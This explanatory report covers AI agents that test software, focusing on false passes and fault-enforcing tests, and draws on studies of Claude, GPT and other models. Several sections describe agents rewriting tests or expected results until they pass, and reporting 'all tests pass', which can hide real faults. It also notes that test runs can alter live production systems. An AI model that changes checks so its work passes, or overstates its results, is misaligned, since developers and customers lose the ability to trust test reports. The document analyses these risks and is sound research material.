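# AI agents that test software: false passes, and changes to the systems under test

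## What does an AI agent do when it tests software?

Software testing means running a program under chosen conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. Programmers automated much of this long ago by writing small programs, also called tests, that run the main program's code and report a pass or a failure. A computer can run thousands of these tests in minutes. But people still had to write them and keep them up to date, which was costly. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (Augusto, Bertolino and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that testing takes from 15% to 80% of a project's budget.

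Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of the work of testing software. Augusto and colleagues list writing tests, choosing inputs, working out expected results and repairing faulty programs among the tasks researchers have given to models. The newest products use the model as part of an agent. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a given goal. A testing agent is a coding agent that writes, runs, repairs or judges tests. It often writes the product's code too.

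An AI agent that tests software can report a pass when the software is broken. It can also change or destroy part of the system under test (the program, service or database being tested). Both risks arise from ordinary testing steps, as a small example shows.

### One test of a discount

An online shop takes 10% off every order of $100 or more. A function is a named piece of a program that takes in values and hands back a result. The shop's discount function might look like this in the programming language Python, with a test beneath it:

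```python
def price_to_pay(order_total):
    if order_total > 100:
        return order_total * 0.90
    return order_total

def test_large_order_gets_discount():
    assert price_to_pay(200) == 180
```

The test's input is 200, the order total that it passes to the function. Its assertion is the last line, the statement that must be true for the test to pass. Testers call whatever determines the correct result the oracle. Here the oracle is the shop's rule, which somebody applied by taking 10% off $200 and writing down 180.

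The test passes even though the function is wrong. The rule covers orders of $100 or more, but the code uses >, which means "greater than", so a customer who spends exactly $100 pays $100 instead of $90. A test that expects 90 for an input of 100 would expose the fault. An agent that never saw the rule and used the program as the oracle might instead see that the function returns 100 and record 100 as correct. This produces a fault-enforcing test, which passes on the faulty code and fails once somebody fixes it.

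### One change, from proposal to report

Most teams run their tests through continuous integration, in which a server builds and tests the software automatically each time someone proposes a change. The proposal is usually a pull request, a set of code changes that colleagues review and test before merging it into the shared code. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* reports that developers spent 11.5 billion minutes in a year running tests on GitHub Actions, the code-hosting company's automation service, up 35%.

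An agent adds its own loop to this process. As Robbes and colleagues describe it, a surrounding program called the harness sends the task to the model. The model returns text that may contain tool calls, such as a request to open a file or run a command. The harness carries out these calls, in some set-ups only after a person approves them, and sends the conversation back to the model with the results added. The loop repeats until the model's output states that the task is complete, unless a person or a limit in the harness stops it first.

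Suppose a programmer at the shop opens a pull request to lower the discount threshold from $100 to $50. The shop's test suite, its collection of tests, already contains the test above and another that checks that an $80 order costs $80.

| Step | What happens with the discount change | Does the agent decide what is correct? | What can it write to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the change | The agent finds 50 where the function used to have 100 | Yes: it infers what the programmer intended | Nothing, if its tools can only read |
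| Write or select tests | It adds a test that expects a $60 order to cost $54 | Yes: it supplies the 54 | Test files |
| Run the tests | The $200 and $60 tests pass; the $80 test fails, because the function now returns 72 | No: the computer compares two numbers | Anything the tested program writes to, including databases and outside services |
| Read the failure | It looks for the reason why 72 appears instead of 80 | Yes: it blames either the code or the test | Nothing, if it only reads |
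| Edit something | It changes 80 to 72 in the test, or 50 back to 100 in the code | Yes: the edit settles the matter | Test files, product code, settings |
| Report | It states that all tests pass and describes its edits | Yes: it declares the work complete | Comments, pull requests and, in some set-ups, new commits (saved sets of changes) |

Most of the difficulty is in deciding how to handle the failed $80 test. If the shop meant to lower the threshold, the test is out of date and the agent should change 80 to 72. If the programmer lowered the threshold by accident while working on something else, the test has caught a real fault, and the same edit would hide it. The two files look identical in both cases, so the agent has to learn what the shop intended from the pull request description, a written specification or a person.

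Running the tests can also cause lasting changes, even if the agent edits no files. The discount function only does a calculation, but a test of the whole checkout places an order, which may add a record to a database, lower the stock count and send a confirmation email. Lasting changes like these, other than the test's own report, are called side effects.

How much a side effect matters depends on which system it affects. Production is the live system that customers depend on. Staging is a copy used for trials, ideally with its own database and no way to email real customers. Robbes and colleagues note that some coding agents can run arbitrary commands in a terminal while others are limited to a restricted set, and that users who trust the agent can set the harness to accept every tool call without asking. An agent with a terminal can reach any system that its passwords and network connections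 give it access to. If that includes production, a careless test run can damage live data.

### The four possible results

A test either passes or fails, and the behaviour it checks either works or does not. That makes four combinations.

| | The software behaves as intended | The behaviour is broken |
|---|---|---|
| The test passes | True pass | False pass |
| The test fails | False alarm | True failure |

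The $80 test's failure is a false alarm if the shop lowered its threshold on purpose, and a true failure if the programmer lowered it by mistake. Someone investigates in either case, because a failed test normally holds up the merge. A false alarm wastes time and annoys people, but it tends to be recognized because the investigator finds nothing wrong with the software.

A false pass produces the same green tick as a true pass, so the change goes into the product and no one has a reason to open the test again. The shop may never hear about the fault unless a customer who paid full price on a $100 order reports it.

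Using an agent does not obviously help here, because agents also rely on failures to guide their work. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark study by Shang and colleagues in which three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode) could repair failing tests. They did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behaviour. The suggested explanation is that the agents act on errors from running the tests, so a passing test gives them nothing to react to. Counting false passes requires information that the test run does not contain, which can come, for instance, from checking a sample of passes by hand or planting faults on purpose.

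### Coverage, regressions and mutants

Code coverage is the share of the product's code that the tests run. It is easy to measure and reliably identifies code that no test has run. Some testing agents use it to decide what to test next. *LLM-Based Agentic Systems for Software Engineering* (Tang and Runkler, 2026) describes one such system, CoverUp, which repeatedly directs the model to code its tests have not yet reached. But coverage measures only whether a line ran. The $200 and $80 tests together run every line of the original discount function, so coverage is 100% even though the fault at exactly $100 is still there. Coverage would stay at 100% even if both tests still called the function but no longer checked its result.

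A regression is a fault that a change introduces into something that used to work. If the shop adds a loyalty bonus and large orders stop getting their 10% off, that is a regression. Teams keep old tests and rerun them on every change mainly to catch such faults. An old test has an advantage over a newly written one because someone decided what the correct result was before the current change was made.

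Mutation testing asks whether the tests would notice a fault if there were one. A tool makes many small changes to the program, each producing a faulty version or "mutant", and runs the tests against every mutant. Take three mutants of the original discount function. One replaces 0.90 with 0.80, so that a $200 order costs $160, and the $200 test fails as it should. Another replaces > with <, so that a $200 order gets no discount, and the same test catches it. A third replaces > with >=, which means "greater than or equal to", and both tests still pass. The tests have caught two mutants out of three. The survivor tells the team that no test looks at an order of exactly $100. (It also happens to be the correct version of the rule, a reminder that a tool which makes mutants has no idea what the shop wants.)

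### Three current products

Playwright, Microsoft's open-source tool for controlling web browsers, comes with three test agents. The planner explores an application and writes a test plan in ordinary language, including the expected results. The generator turns the plan into tests and tries out its assertions on the running application. The healer takes a failing test, replays the steps, inspects the page, proposes a patch and reruns the test until it passes or built-in limits stop the loop.

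Two details of this design are relevant to false passes. First, a product requirements document is optional for the planner, and without one the expected results are based on the user's request and what the application already does. Second, the healer's documented output is either a passing test or, if it judges that the function is broken, a skipped one. A skipped test does not count as a failure, so a team that watches only for failures could miss a fault that the healer had correctly found.

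Copilot cloud agent works on a wider range of tasks, including fixing bugs and improving test coverage. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, it changes code and runs automated tests in its own temporary environment. For each task, it can change only one repository (a project's store of code and its history), on one branch, and it opens one pull request. A session lasts at most 59 minutes. GitHub also offers Agentic Workflows, which run coding agents inside its automation service to investigate failed test runs and suggest fixes, among other chores. According to GitHub's *Continuous AI in practice*, these workflows produce pull requests, issues and comments for developers to consider, and do not commit changes autonomously.

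Anthropic suggests asking Claude Code, its coding agent, in turn to find the functions that no test covers, add tests, add cases for unusual conditions, and then "run the new tests and fix any failures". The last request leaves open whether to change the test or the product, the same choice that arose with the $80 order. Claude Code can also run inside continuous integration. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* describes a set-up in which the agent analyses code, makes changes and pushes commits, either when someone mentions it in a comment or automatically on any event in the repository.

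### How common such agents are

Coding agents often leave traces in a repository, such as a configuration file or a line that names the agent as co-author. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for these traces and estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% had adopted a coding agent by 21 February 2026. The lower figure includes only projects with a visible trace. The upper figure also allows for use that left no trace, because many projects with agent configuration files show no agent in their commits, and some projects without such files probably used agents without showing it either.

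Those numbers had changed by early April, when *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search and got 26.46% to 32.89% for nearly the same set of projects. Among 12,794 projects created after August 2025, the estimate was 71.83% to 76.15%. The second range is probably not typical of all new software, since a large share of these projects are tools for building or using AI agents.

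More than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, some 110 million, began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. EconoTimes' news report *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) takes these figures from GitHub's annual Octoverse review. GitHub linked the rise to better models, broader agent tools and more work running in the cloud, without crediting any one of them.

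These counts cover agents that write code, and testing is only part of that work. The measured share depends on the method. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 23% of agents' commits changed test files, compared with 13% of people's. Milanese and colleagues instead looked at whole pull requests, using 114,134 from 391 Java projects. They found almost no difference, with test code changed in 60.1% of pull requests involving an agent and 59.4% of the rest.

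The near-tie was misleading because projects differ both in how much they test and in how much they use agents. When Milanese and colleagues compared pull requests of equal size within the same project, the odds that one changed test code were 1.65 times as high if an agent had taken part. In a project where 60% of people's pull requests change test code, about 71% of agent-supported ones would. Agent-supported pull requests added tests more often than the others, and modified or deleted existing tests less often. The data end in April 2026, before most of the growth that GitHub reported.

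## What happens when an agent writes tests from code that is already wrong?

An agent that relies mainly on the code to learn what the software should do tends to take a test's expected result from what the code does now. If the code is wrong, the result is a fault-enforcing test, like the one that recorded $100 as the correct price of a $100 order.

### Where the expected result comes from

Testers call the difficulty of determining a program's correct output the oracle problem. It is much older than language models. For most real programs nobody has a list of correct outputs, and working them out by hand is slow.

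*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which a language model writes the oracle or acts as one. It sorts the oracles by which of seven sources a tester could cite to defend a verdict. Here is what each source would give for a $100 order at the shop, where the faulty discount function charges full price.

| Source of the expected result | Expected price of a $100 order | Would the test expose the fault? |
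|---|---|---|
| A written specification | $90 | Yes |
| The current code | $100 | No |
| A separate program that does the same job | $90, if its programmers got the boundary right | If they did |
| An earlier version of the code | Whatever that version charged | Only if the fault is new |
| The model's general knowledge | $90 or $100, since shops use both rules | By luck |
| A person's judgement | $90, if the person knows the rule | If they do |
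| Obvious trouble, such as a crash | None, because the function runs normally | No |

A test whose expected result comes from the current code can detect later changes, but it cannot expose a fault already in that code, because the faulty output becomes the expected result. Yet most generators work from code. Augusto and colleagues found that 75% of the model-based approaches to writing oracles put the program under test in the prompt, while 30% included a specification. In Mughal and Bilal's review, 42 of the 83 studies used no specification.

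### Why the tests that would expose the fault disappear

Given the discount function and no written rule, an agent might write this test:

```python
def test_order_of_exactly_100():
    assert price_to_pay(100) == 100
```

The test passes, and it looks careful to a reviewer because it checks the exact boundary. Months later a customer complains, and a programmer corrects the function. It now returns 90, so the test fails. The programmer has to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong, and someone who trusts the test may undo the fix.

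Another agent might correctly expect 90. Its test would fail on the current code, and test generators commonly discard such a test or have the model rewrite it until it passes. Meta's TestGen-LLM, for instance, keeps a test only if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage, according to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026).

Discarding failing tests is sensible because a team that investigated every failure would spend much of its time on bad tests. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) reports that about half of generated tests fail, probably in most cases because the model got the expected result wrong. But a test that exposes an existing fault also fails, so the team discards it too.

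In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) run each generated test on both the faulty and the corrected code, then sort the tests into four classes by the results. The discount function can illustrate each class.

| Generated test | On the faulty code | On the corrected code | Class | Does a "must pass" rule keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
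| A $100 order costs $90 | Fails | Passes | Fault-revealing | No |
| A $100 order costs $100 | Passes | Fails | Fault-enforcing | Yes |
| A $200 order costs $180 | Passes | Passes | Weak | Yes |
| A $200 order costs $190 | Fails | Fails | Invalid | No |

A weak test is weak against one particular fault, and the $200 test may well catch others. If a tool keeps only passing tests, each one is either weak or fault-enforcing, so none can reveal a fault that the code already contained.

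### Early measurements

*Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023) warned that tests written from incorrect code would hinder repairs, because they would fail when the code was later fixed.

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, measured how much the code affects a model's judgement of a test assertion. They showed four models correct assertions, alongside either correct code or code with a planted fault, and asked whether each assertion was correct. With the whole class (a unit of Java code) and its documentation in the prompt, DeepSeek V3 accepted 55% of the assertions next to correct code and 39% next to faulty code. For the other three models, acceptance was 7 to 14 percentage points lower next to faulty code.

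The models therefore used information besides the code, including test and variable names. When the researchers replaced descriptive names with labels like "test0" and "var0", GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by up to 15.4 points.

In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had eleven models write whole tests. On 41 examples from real projects, the tests detected 13.5% of bugs when the prompt contained the correct code and 7.1% when it contained the faulty code, so they missed most bugs either way. Huang and colleagues concluded that generated tests suit mature code, where the aim is to prevent new faults, and that on young code they are more likely to "bake in" errors.

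### Planted faults in 145 pull requests

The 2024 studies looked at tests at a single moment. Charoosaei and colleagues also followed tests through the later history of three large Python projects: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They took 145 merged pull requests (50 each from SciPy and Qiskit, and 45 from pandas) and for each simulated a programmer who submits a faulty change and accepts the generated tests without checking them.

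To make the faults, they produced 60,780 mutants of the code around each change. They then filtered the mutants twice:

- They removed every mutant that the project's own tests caught, on the assumption that the team would not have merged it. The existing tests caught 58.6% of the testable mutants in SciPy and 54.0% in Qiskit, but only 16.0% in pandas.
- Some of the survivors behave exactly like the original program and so are not faults at all. To weed these out, the researchers showed a model the original and mutated functions together and gave it eight attempts to write a test that told them apart. They kept the 17,538 mutants for which it succeeded.

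Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then wrote a test for each fault. Its prompt contained the code from before the pull request, the faulty code after it and the differences between the two, but not the correct version. The model had up to six turns to produce a test that ran the changed lines and passed. If it ran out of turns, the researchers kept its last test that ran those lines, even if that test failed, so that they could count the tests an ordinary tool would discard for failing.

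| Class of test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |
| Number of tests | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |

Fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones by a factor of 3.5 to 6.5. The exact shares are uncertain because pull requests varied a lot. For SciPy, the 95% interval for the fault-enforcing share runs from 8.4% to 26.2%. It is much more certain that fault-enforcing tests were more common, because in each project their entire interval lies above the one for fault-revealing tests. In 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one planted fault led to a fault-enforcing test.

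These percentages include failing tests that a team would not normally see. Of the tests that passed on the faulty code, about 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas were fault-enforcing, and the rest were weak.

Charoosaei and colleagues suggest that tools should report a failing test as a possible fault in the code instead of discarding it. In their experiment, 626 of the 5,389 tests that failed on the faulty code had detected the planted fault, so a developer would have to investigate roughly nine failures to find one real fault. Every change in the experiment contained a fault, so the ratio would be worse in ordinary work, where many changes are sound.

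The headline figure of 8% to 17% is a share of tests written for faulty changes. The share among all tests that agents write must be lower, and how much lower depends on how often the code is already faulty when an agent writes tests for it.

Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests checked for an exception, the error a program raises when it cannot continue normally. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error, and the generated test asserted that it should. A person would probably have found an error on the default call suspicious. Even with exception tests excluded, fault-enforcing tests were still 2.6 to 4.3 times as common as fault-revealing ones, so exceptions do not account for the overall imbalance.

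### What happens to these tests later

Charoosaei and colleagues tested whether the problem goes away by itself. For 2,480 pairs of a fault and a test that enforced it, they put the fault back into later versions of its project, through as many as 49 further pull requests, and reran the test. At the end, 85.5% of the tests in SciPy, 82.8% in Qiskit and 90.9% in pandas still passed with the fault and failed without it. Nearly all the other pairs dropped out because developers had rewritten the code that held the fault. Generated tests started to detect the fault in only seven cases, all in pandas, where later code changes happened to expose crashes.

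The simulation shows that ordinary development, over a median of four to nine months depending on the project, rarely disturbs a test written from faulty code. This is not surprising, since a test stays the same unless someone edits it, and nobody in the simulation was looking for the faults. The developers' own tests offered limited help. They later failed on 36.3% of the faults in SciPy, but on only 6.1% in Qiskit and 7.6% in pandas.

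A final experiment let faults accumulate. Starting from one faulty pull request, the researchers moved through the later ones, adding at most one new fault and a test that enforced it each time. Some of the 246 simulated histories ended with more than 20 faults in the code at once. By the end, generated tests still enforced 83% to 92% of the faults. The developers' tests detected 14% to 30%, counting a fault as detected only if a test failed both with all the faults present and with that fault alone. If every failure with all the faults present were a real detection, the range would be 34% to 57%.

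Charoosaei and colleagues call this a deliberately adverse stress test. The low detection rates are partly due to how they chose the faults. The project's tests had initially missed every fault, so any detection had to come from later changes to the tests or the code.

Artificial faults have other limits. Small edits to operators and constants resemble typos more than misunderstood requirements. The researchers read the fault-revealing tests and found that many involved obvious, unrealistic mutations. They had also kept only faults that a model could expose when given the correct code for comparison. Both facts suggest that the 2.4% to 4.8% share of fault-revealing tests is, if anything, too high.

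The study also can't distinguish between its two suspected causes. The model may copy the code's behaviour from the start, or it may begin with the right expected result and change it when the test fails. Someone would have to repeat the experiment without the "must pass" rule to find out.

### Does a written specification cure the problem?

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, studied faults that arose naturally when five models wrote solutions to short Python exercises. The researchers selected wrong solutions that failed only a few of the exercises' reference tests. The models then wrote tests from the exercise's description, the faulty solution, or both. They could repair tests that did not compile, but not tests that failed.

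With every model, tests written from the description alone detected the most faults. Adding the faulty code to the prompt lowered the share of faults detected by 9 to 18 percentage points. Tests written from both the description and the code detected only 1.9 points more than tests written from the code alone. So models copy faults from the code into their tests even when the tests aren't required to pass.

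Konstantinou and colleagues also imitated an ordinary coding session, in which one conversation contains the task, the faulty solution and then a request for tests. The tests detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% when a fresh conversation contained only the task description. Asking the models to summarize the code, reason step by step or check their own answers did not eliminate the difference. When asked to check its work, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests but still detected fewer faults than it did from the description alone. Average line coverage was above 95% in most set-ups, so a team could not have identified the problem from coverage alone.

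On this evidence, giving an agent the specification is not enough if it also reads the code. Huang and colleagues reported a more hopeful result, a 34% improvement in bug detection from adding descriptions, but they used older models, and many of the faults in their study were easier to find. The 2026 experiment is probably the better guide to faults that survive a first round of testing.

Hiding the code also has a drawback, because an agent needs to know what it is calling. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026) gave two models the inputs that trigger 36 real Java bugs and asked only for the assertions. With no product code in the prompt, 49% of the results compiled and 41% correctly distinguished the buggy version from the fixed one. With the whole buggy class in the prompt, those figures rose to 76% and 54%. The faulty code helped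 at least partly because more of the assertions compiled. The models had no written specification to use instead of the code.

One compromise is to show the model how to call the code but not how it works. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eisty, 2026) tested this on ten real bugs in a Java library. Five models received a plain-language requirement and the method's name and types, then wrote code to determine the correct result. On average, the best model (DeepSeek-V3) agreed with the researchers' reading of the requirement in 89% of test cases and the weakest (Mistral-7B) in 66%. Four of the five agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program's actual behaviour, as an independent check should.

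The conditions were favourable, though, because Ma and Eisty wrote each requirement after studying how developers had fixed the bug, so it described the behaviour in question. Real requirements often leave out such details. Ma and Eisty call their work a pilot study.

In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) collected 6,066 faulty programs that five models had written, choosing faults that fewer than a quarter of the available tests exposed. An input triggers a fault if the faulty and correct programs give different outputs for it, but a test detects the fault only if its expected result is also correct. For example, a $100 order triggers the discount fault, but a test with an expected charge of $100 does not detect it. On average, the generated test suites triggered 32% to 39% of the faults and detected 1% to 2%.

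The researchers then kept the triggering inputs, removed the assertions and had a model write new ones from the task description, with the faulty program hidden from it. In suites selected by mutation testing, detection rose by about 6.6 points on average. The largest rise was for GPT-5-mini on the BigCodeBench exercises, from 1% to 28.6%. The same model reached 22.8% on another set of exercises, and no other combination of model and exercises got above 14%. A shortage of suitable inputs explains only part of these low rates, since the original inputs had triggered 77% of the faults in the BigCodeBench case with GPT-5-mini.

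These numbers call for some caution because the explanation for one result seems incomplete. Suites selected by line or branch coverage did not improve, which Hamidi and colleagues attribute to the inputs staying the same. But new assertions improved detection in the other suites without new inputs.

### Would a stronger model avoid the problem?

None of these studies used a leading model of late 2026. Charoosaei and colleagues tested only Claude Haiku 4.5. The experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues and by Hamidi and colleagues both used that model along with GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, all small, inexpensive or old by current standards. Bodicoat and colleagues used StarCoder and a version of GPT-4o-mini from July 2024. The percentages in these studies are probably a poor guide to how often the best current agents make this mistake.

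Charoosaei and colleagues suspect that stronger models could make the problem worse, because they follow the instruction to produce a passing test more reliably. This is a guess, and the opposite is also plausible, because a stronger model should be better at detecting when code conflicts with a name, a comment or common practice. For example, it might flag a default call that always raises an error.

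The discount boundary is harder because nothing in the function shows whether a $100 order qualifies. Even a very capable model needs the shop's rule. If it has the rule and writes the correct test, that test will fail on the faulty function, and a tool that keeps only passing tests will discard it.

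## Are tests written by agents worse than tests written by people?

Recent agents' tests score about as well as people's, and sometimes better, on most measures that researchers have applied to both. The strongest evidence covers few programming languages and models, and results from everyday projects are more mixed. Even a test that enforces faulty behavior can score well on nearly all of these measures.

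### Undoing a fix to see whether its test fails

When programmers fix a bug, they often add a test in the same commit to stop the bug from coming back. Leith (2026), in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored*, used such commits to score tests one at a time. The historical-revert method has four steps:

1. Go to the commit that introduced the test and confirm that the test passes.
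2. Put the product files that the commit changed back to their earlier versions, but keep the test.
3. Run the test again. If it fails, it counts as effective.
4. If it still passes, check whether it ran any of the changed lines. This separates tests with assertions that are too loose from tests that never reached the change.

Suppose a commit corrects the shop's discount function and adds a test that a $100 order costs $90. Undoing the correction brings the price back to $100, so the test fails, as it should. A test that a $200 order costs $180 would pass with or without the correction, so it would not count as effective.

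Leith compared tests from three Python projects. People wrote the tests for Django (a framework for building websites) and pandas. An agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the tests for Extractor, a tool that recovers data formats from compiled Apple software. The agent wrote all of Extractor, including 1,423 tests, over several weeks under Leith's direction. Only 22% of the agent's test-writing episodes followed a direct request for tests.

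| Measure | Extractor (Claude) | Django (people) | pandas (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that fail when the change is undone | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| Mutants caught, in the lines the commit changed | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Mutants caught, in all the code the test covers | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |
| Tests with a critical design flaw | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Tests with a moderate design flaw | 19.4% | 12.9% | 14.8% |

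The revert scores are too close to show a difference between the projects. With 95% confidence, Leith rules out that Extractor's rate is more than 3.3 percentage points below Django's or more than 1.4 points below pandas's.

The revert method rates some tests effective regardless of what they assert. If a commit adds a new function, undoing the commit removes the function, so the test can't run and counts as effective. Leith confirmed by hand that seven Extractor tests had weak assertions. The method had rated five of them effective, three because the function was new. It also flagged 38 tests across the three projects, but 22 of them turned out to have no defect.

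The mutation scores are lower because each one is for a single test, which isn't expected to catch every mutant in the code it runs. Leith also ran whole test suites against mutants and got 58.8% for Extractor and 58.3% for a similarly sized part of Django. Such scores are better for ranking than as absolute grades. Leith cites earlier research that found only a weak link between mutation scores and the detection of real faults among suites of the same size.

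To find the design flaws, AI agents graded each test on seven questions, such as whether the assertion checks what the test's name describes. Leith then verified every critical flaw by hand. One Extractor test was supposed to show that an exact match takes priority over a partial match, but its data contained only one item, which both kinds of search would find. When Leith disabled the exact match, the test still passed.

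People did somewhat better on this measure, although the counts are tiny (six critical flaws in Extractor, five in Django and one in pandas). Leith's bound allows Extractor's critical rate to be up to 3.2 percentage points above that of pandas, which is a large gap when the pandas rate is 0.3%. The revert and mutation results therefore support the claim that Claude's tests are "not weaker" better than the design review does.

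### Two more projects, and older models

Extractor is one tool by one developer, so Leith looked for other projects with at least 100 tests by recent Claude models and found two, Quay and AWX. Quay stores and distributes packaged software for Red Hat, and AWX is a web interface for running automated administration tasks. Leith scored their agent-written tests with mutants and the design questions, but not with the revert method.

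Quay's agent-written tests caught 44.8% of mutants in the code they covered, and AWX's caught 58.8%. The two human-written sets caught 50.0% and 45.7%. Critical flaws appeared in 8 of 214 Quay tests (3.7%) and 3 of 102 AWX tests (2.9%). A Quay maintainer told Leith that Claude Code had worked largely on its own from a ticket number, with explicit instructions to write tests. The AWX developers did not reply, so it is not known whether people revised those tests before they were added.

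Quay also has tests written by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models, and 10.3% of those had critical flaws, nearly three times the rate for the newer models in the same project. This is a good reason not to judge current agents by studies from 2024 or 2025. All of Leith's evidence concerns Python and Claude, and Leith expects results to depend on the programming language.

### Whole suites written from scratch

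*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, 2026) covered more languages and companies. The researchers removed the existing tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust and had three agents write new ones: Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, Cursor with Grok 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. They also renamed things in the code and deleted much of the documentation to make it harder for the models to recall the original tests.

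| Who wrote the suite | Mutants caught, all projects | Projects under 1,000 lines | Projects of 5,000 to 10,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 81.8% | 86.3% | 75.2% |
| Cursor | 77.6% | 85.2% | 64.7% |
| Codex | 72.4% | 83.7% | 54.6% |
| People | 62.5% | 67.4% | 56.6% |

The agents' lead shrinks as projects grow, and on the largest projects Codex only matched people. Many commercial systems are far larger than 10,000 lines.

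Part of the agents' lead came from writing more tests. Each human-written test covered 8.5 lines of product code on average, compared with 3.7 for Cursor and 2.2 for Claude Code, but Codex's tests averaged 11.6. The researchers also replaced every function with a stub that does nothing and counted the tests that still passed. These made up 8% to 14% of the agents' tests and 11% of people's, so neither group was better at avoiding empty tests.

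The comparison is probably biased in the agents' favor. They had only testing to do and no limit on tokens (the units of text that models process and customers pay for), and the prompt asked for error paths and unusual cases. Open-source maintainers rarely work under such conditions. Pasternak and colleagues also note that companies often have more mature test suites than the ones in the study.

*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap. Generated tests detected faults in 69% of cases, against 17.2% for general-purpose tests written by people. But Leith points out that the model had the bug report and the fix, whereas the human-written suites already existed. The result is therefore better evidence that it helps to know where the bug is than that models write better tests. Coverage was also a poor guide to fault detection here, since the human-written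 tests covered slightly more of the code (88.5% of lines against 84.8%) but missed most of the faults.

### What agents contribute to everyday projects

Controlled comparisons provide little evidence about what agents do when testing is a side task. The best evidence is from Milanese and colleagues, who compared Java pull requests within the same projects. When an agent took part, the odds of adding tests were 1.50 to 1.58 times as high, the odds of modifying existing tests were 0.70 to 0.76 times as high, and the odds of deleting them were 0.51 to 0.77 times as high. A suite that grows this way may collect tests that nobody has updated.

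The agents' new tests looked much like people's. Milanese and colleagues found that they were more likely to contain some kind of oracle (odds ratio 1.71), but detected no difference in most other features of their structure. In the 95 projects that the researchers could build, they also detected no difference in how well tests covered the changed product code. In pull requests that contained only tests, however, the agents' tests covered 11.1 percentage points less of the classes they exercised, though only 11 projects had enough data for that comparison. People also worked on these pull requests, so the results partly reflect their work.

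#### Coverage of agents' own changes

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by agents. Of those that changed product code, 50.4% included no change to any test. The projects' existing tests ran only 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines, so every test could pass without testing any of the change.

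In pull requests where agents changed tests, average coverage of the new lines rose from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. But coverage rose in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. Some of the remaining Java pull requests had no room to improve because the existing tests already ran every changed line. Most of the remaining Python ones added tests that ran other code.

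Error-handling code was tested least. In Python, 81% of the new lines in error-handling blocks were not run by any test. The Java figure is 86%, but it comes from only 43 lines. Dipongkor and colleagues did not measure people's pull requests, so their figures don't show whether agents leave more new code untested than people do.

#### Stand-ins for real components

A mock is a stand-in for a real component in a test. A test of the shop's checkout might replace the payment service with a mock that approves every card. This makes the test fast and repeatable, and avoids side effects such as charging someone. But the test only shows that the checkout works with the mock. If the real service starts to require a postcode, the test will still pass while every customer's payment fails.

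*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1.2 million commits from 2025 in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Among commits that touched tests, 36% of those made by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. In projects where agents were more active, the figures were 36% and 28%. The study did not measure whether the extra mocks hid faults. Mocking a payment service may be sensible, but a test that mocks the discount function it is meant to check does not test that function.

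#### A comparison of 204,673 test files

*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study by number of files and one of the hardest to interpret. It used a program to scan 179,732 Python test files from agents' pull requests and 24,941 from people's, and reports no results from running any of them. Of the assertions the program could classify, 85.4% of the agents' and 88.1% of people's were "strong", meaning that they checked something specific such as an exact value. Agents' files used more unusual inputs. For example, 27.7% of them passed a zero to some function, against 11.2% of people's. Agents' files also contained more signs of flakiness, such as random values and access to files. A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code.

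The assertion figures are weak evidence. Jhanglani and colleagues' program recognized assertions in only 7% of the human-written files and 16% of the agent-written ones. They acknowledge that it missed the assertion style of pytest, a popular Python testing tool, and that this invalidates a direct comparison.

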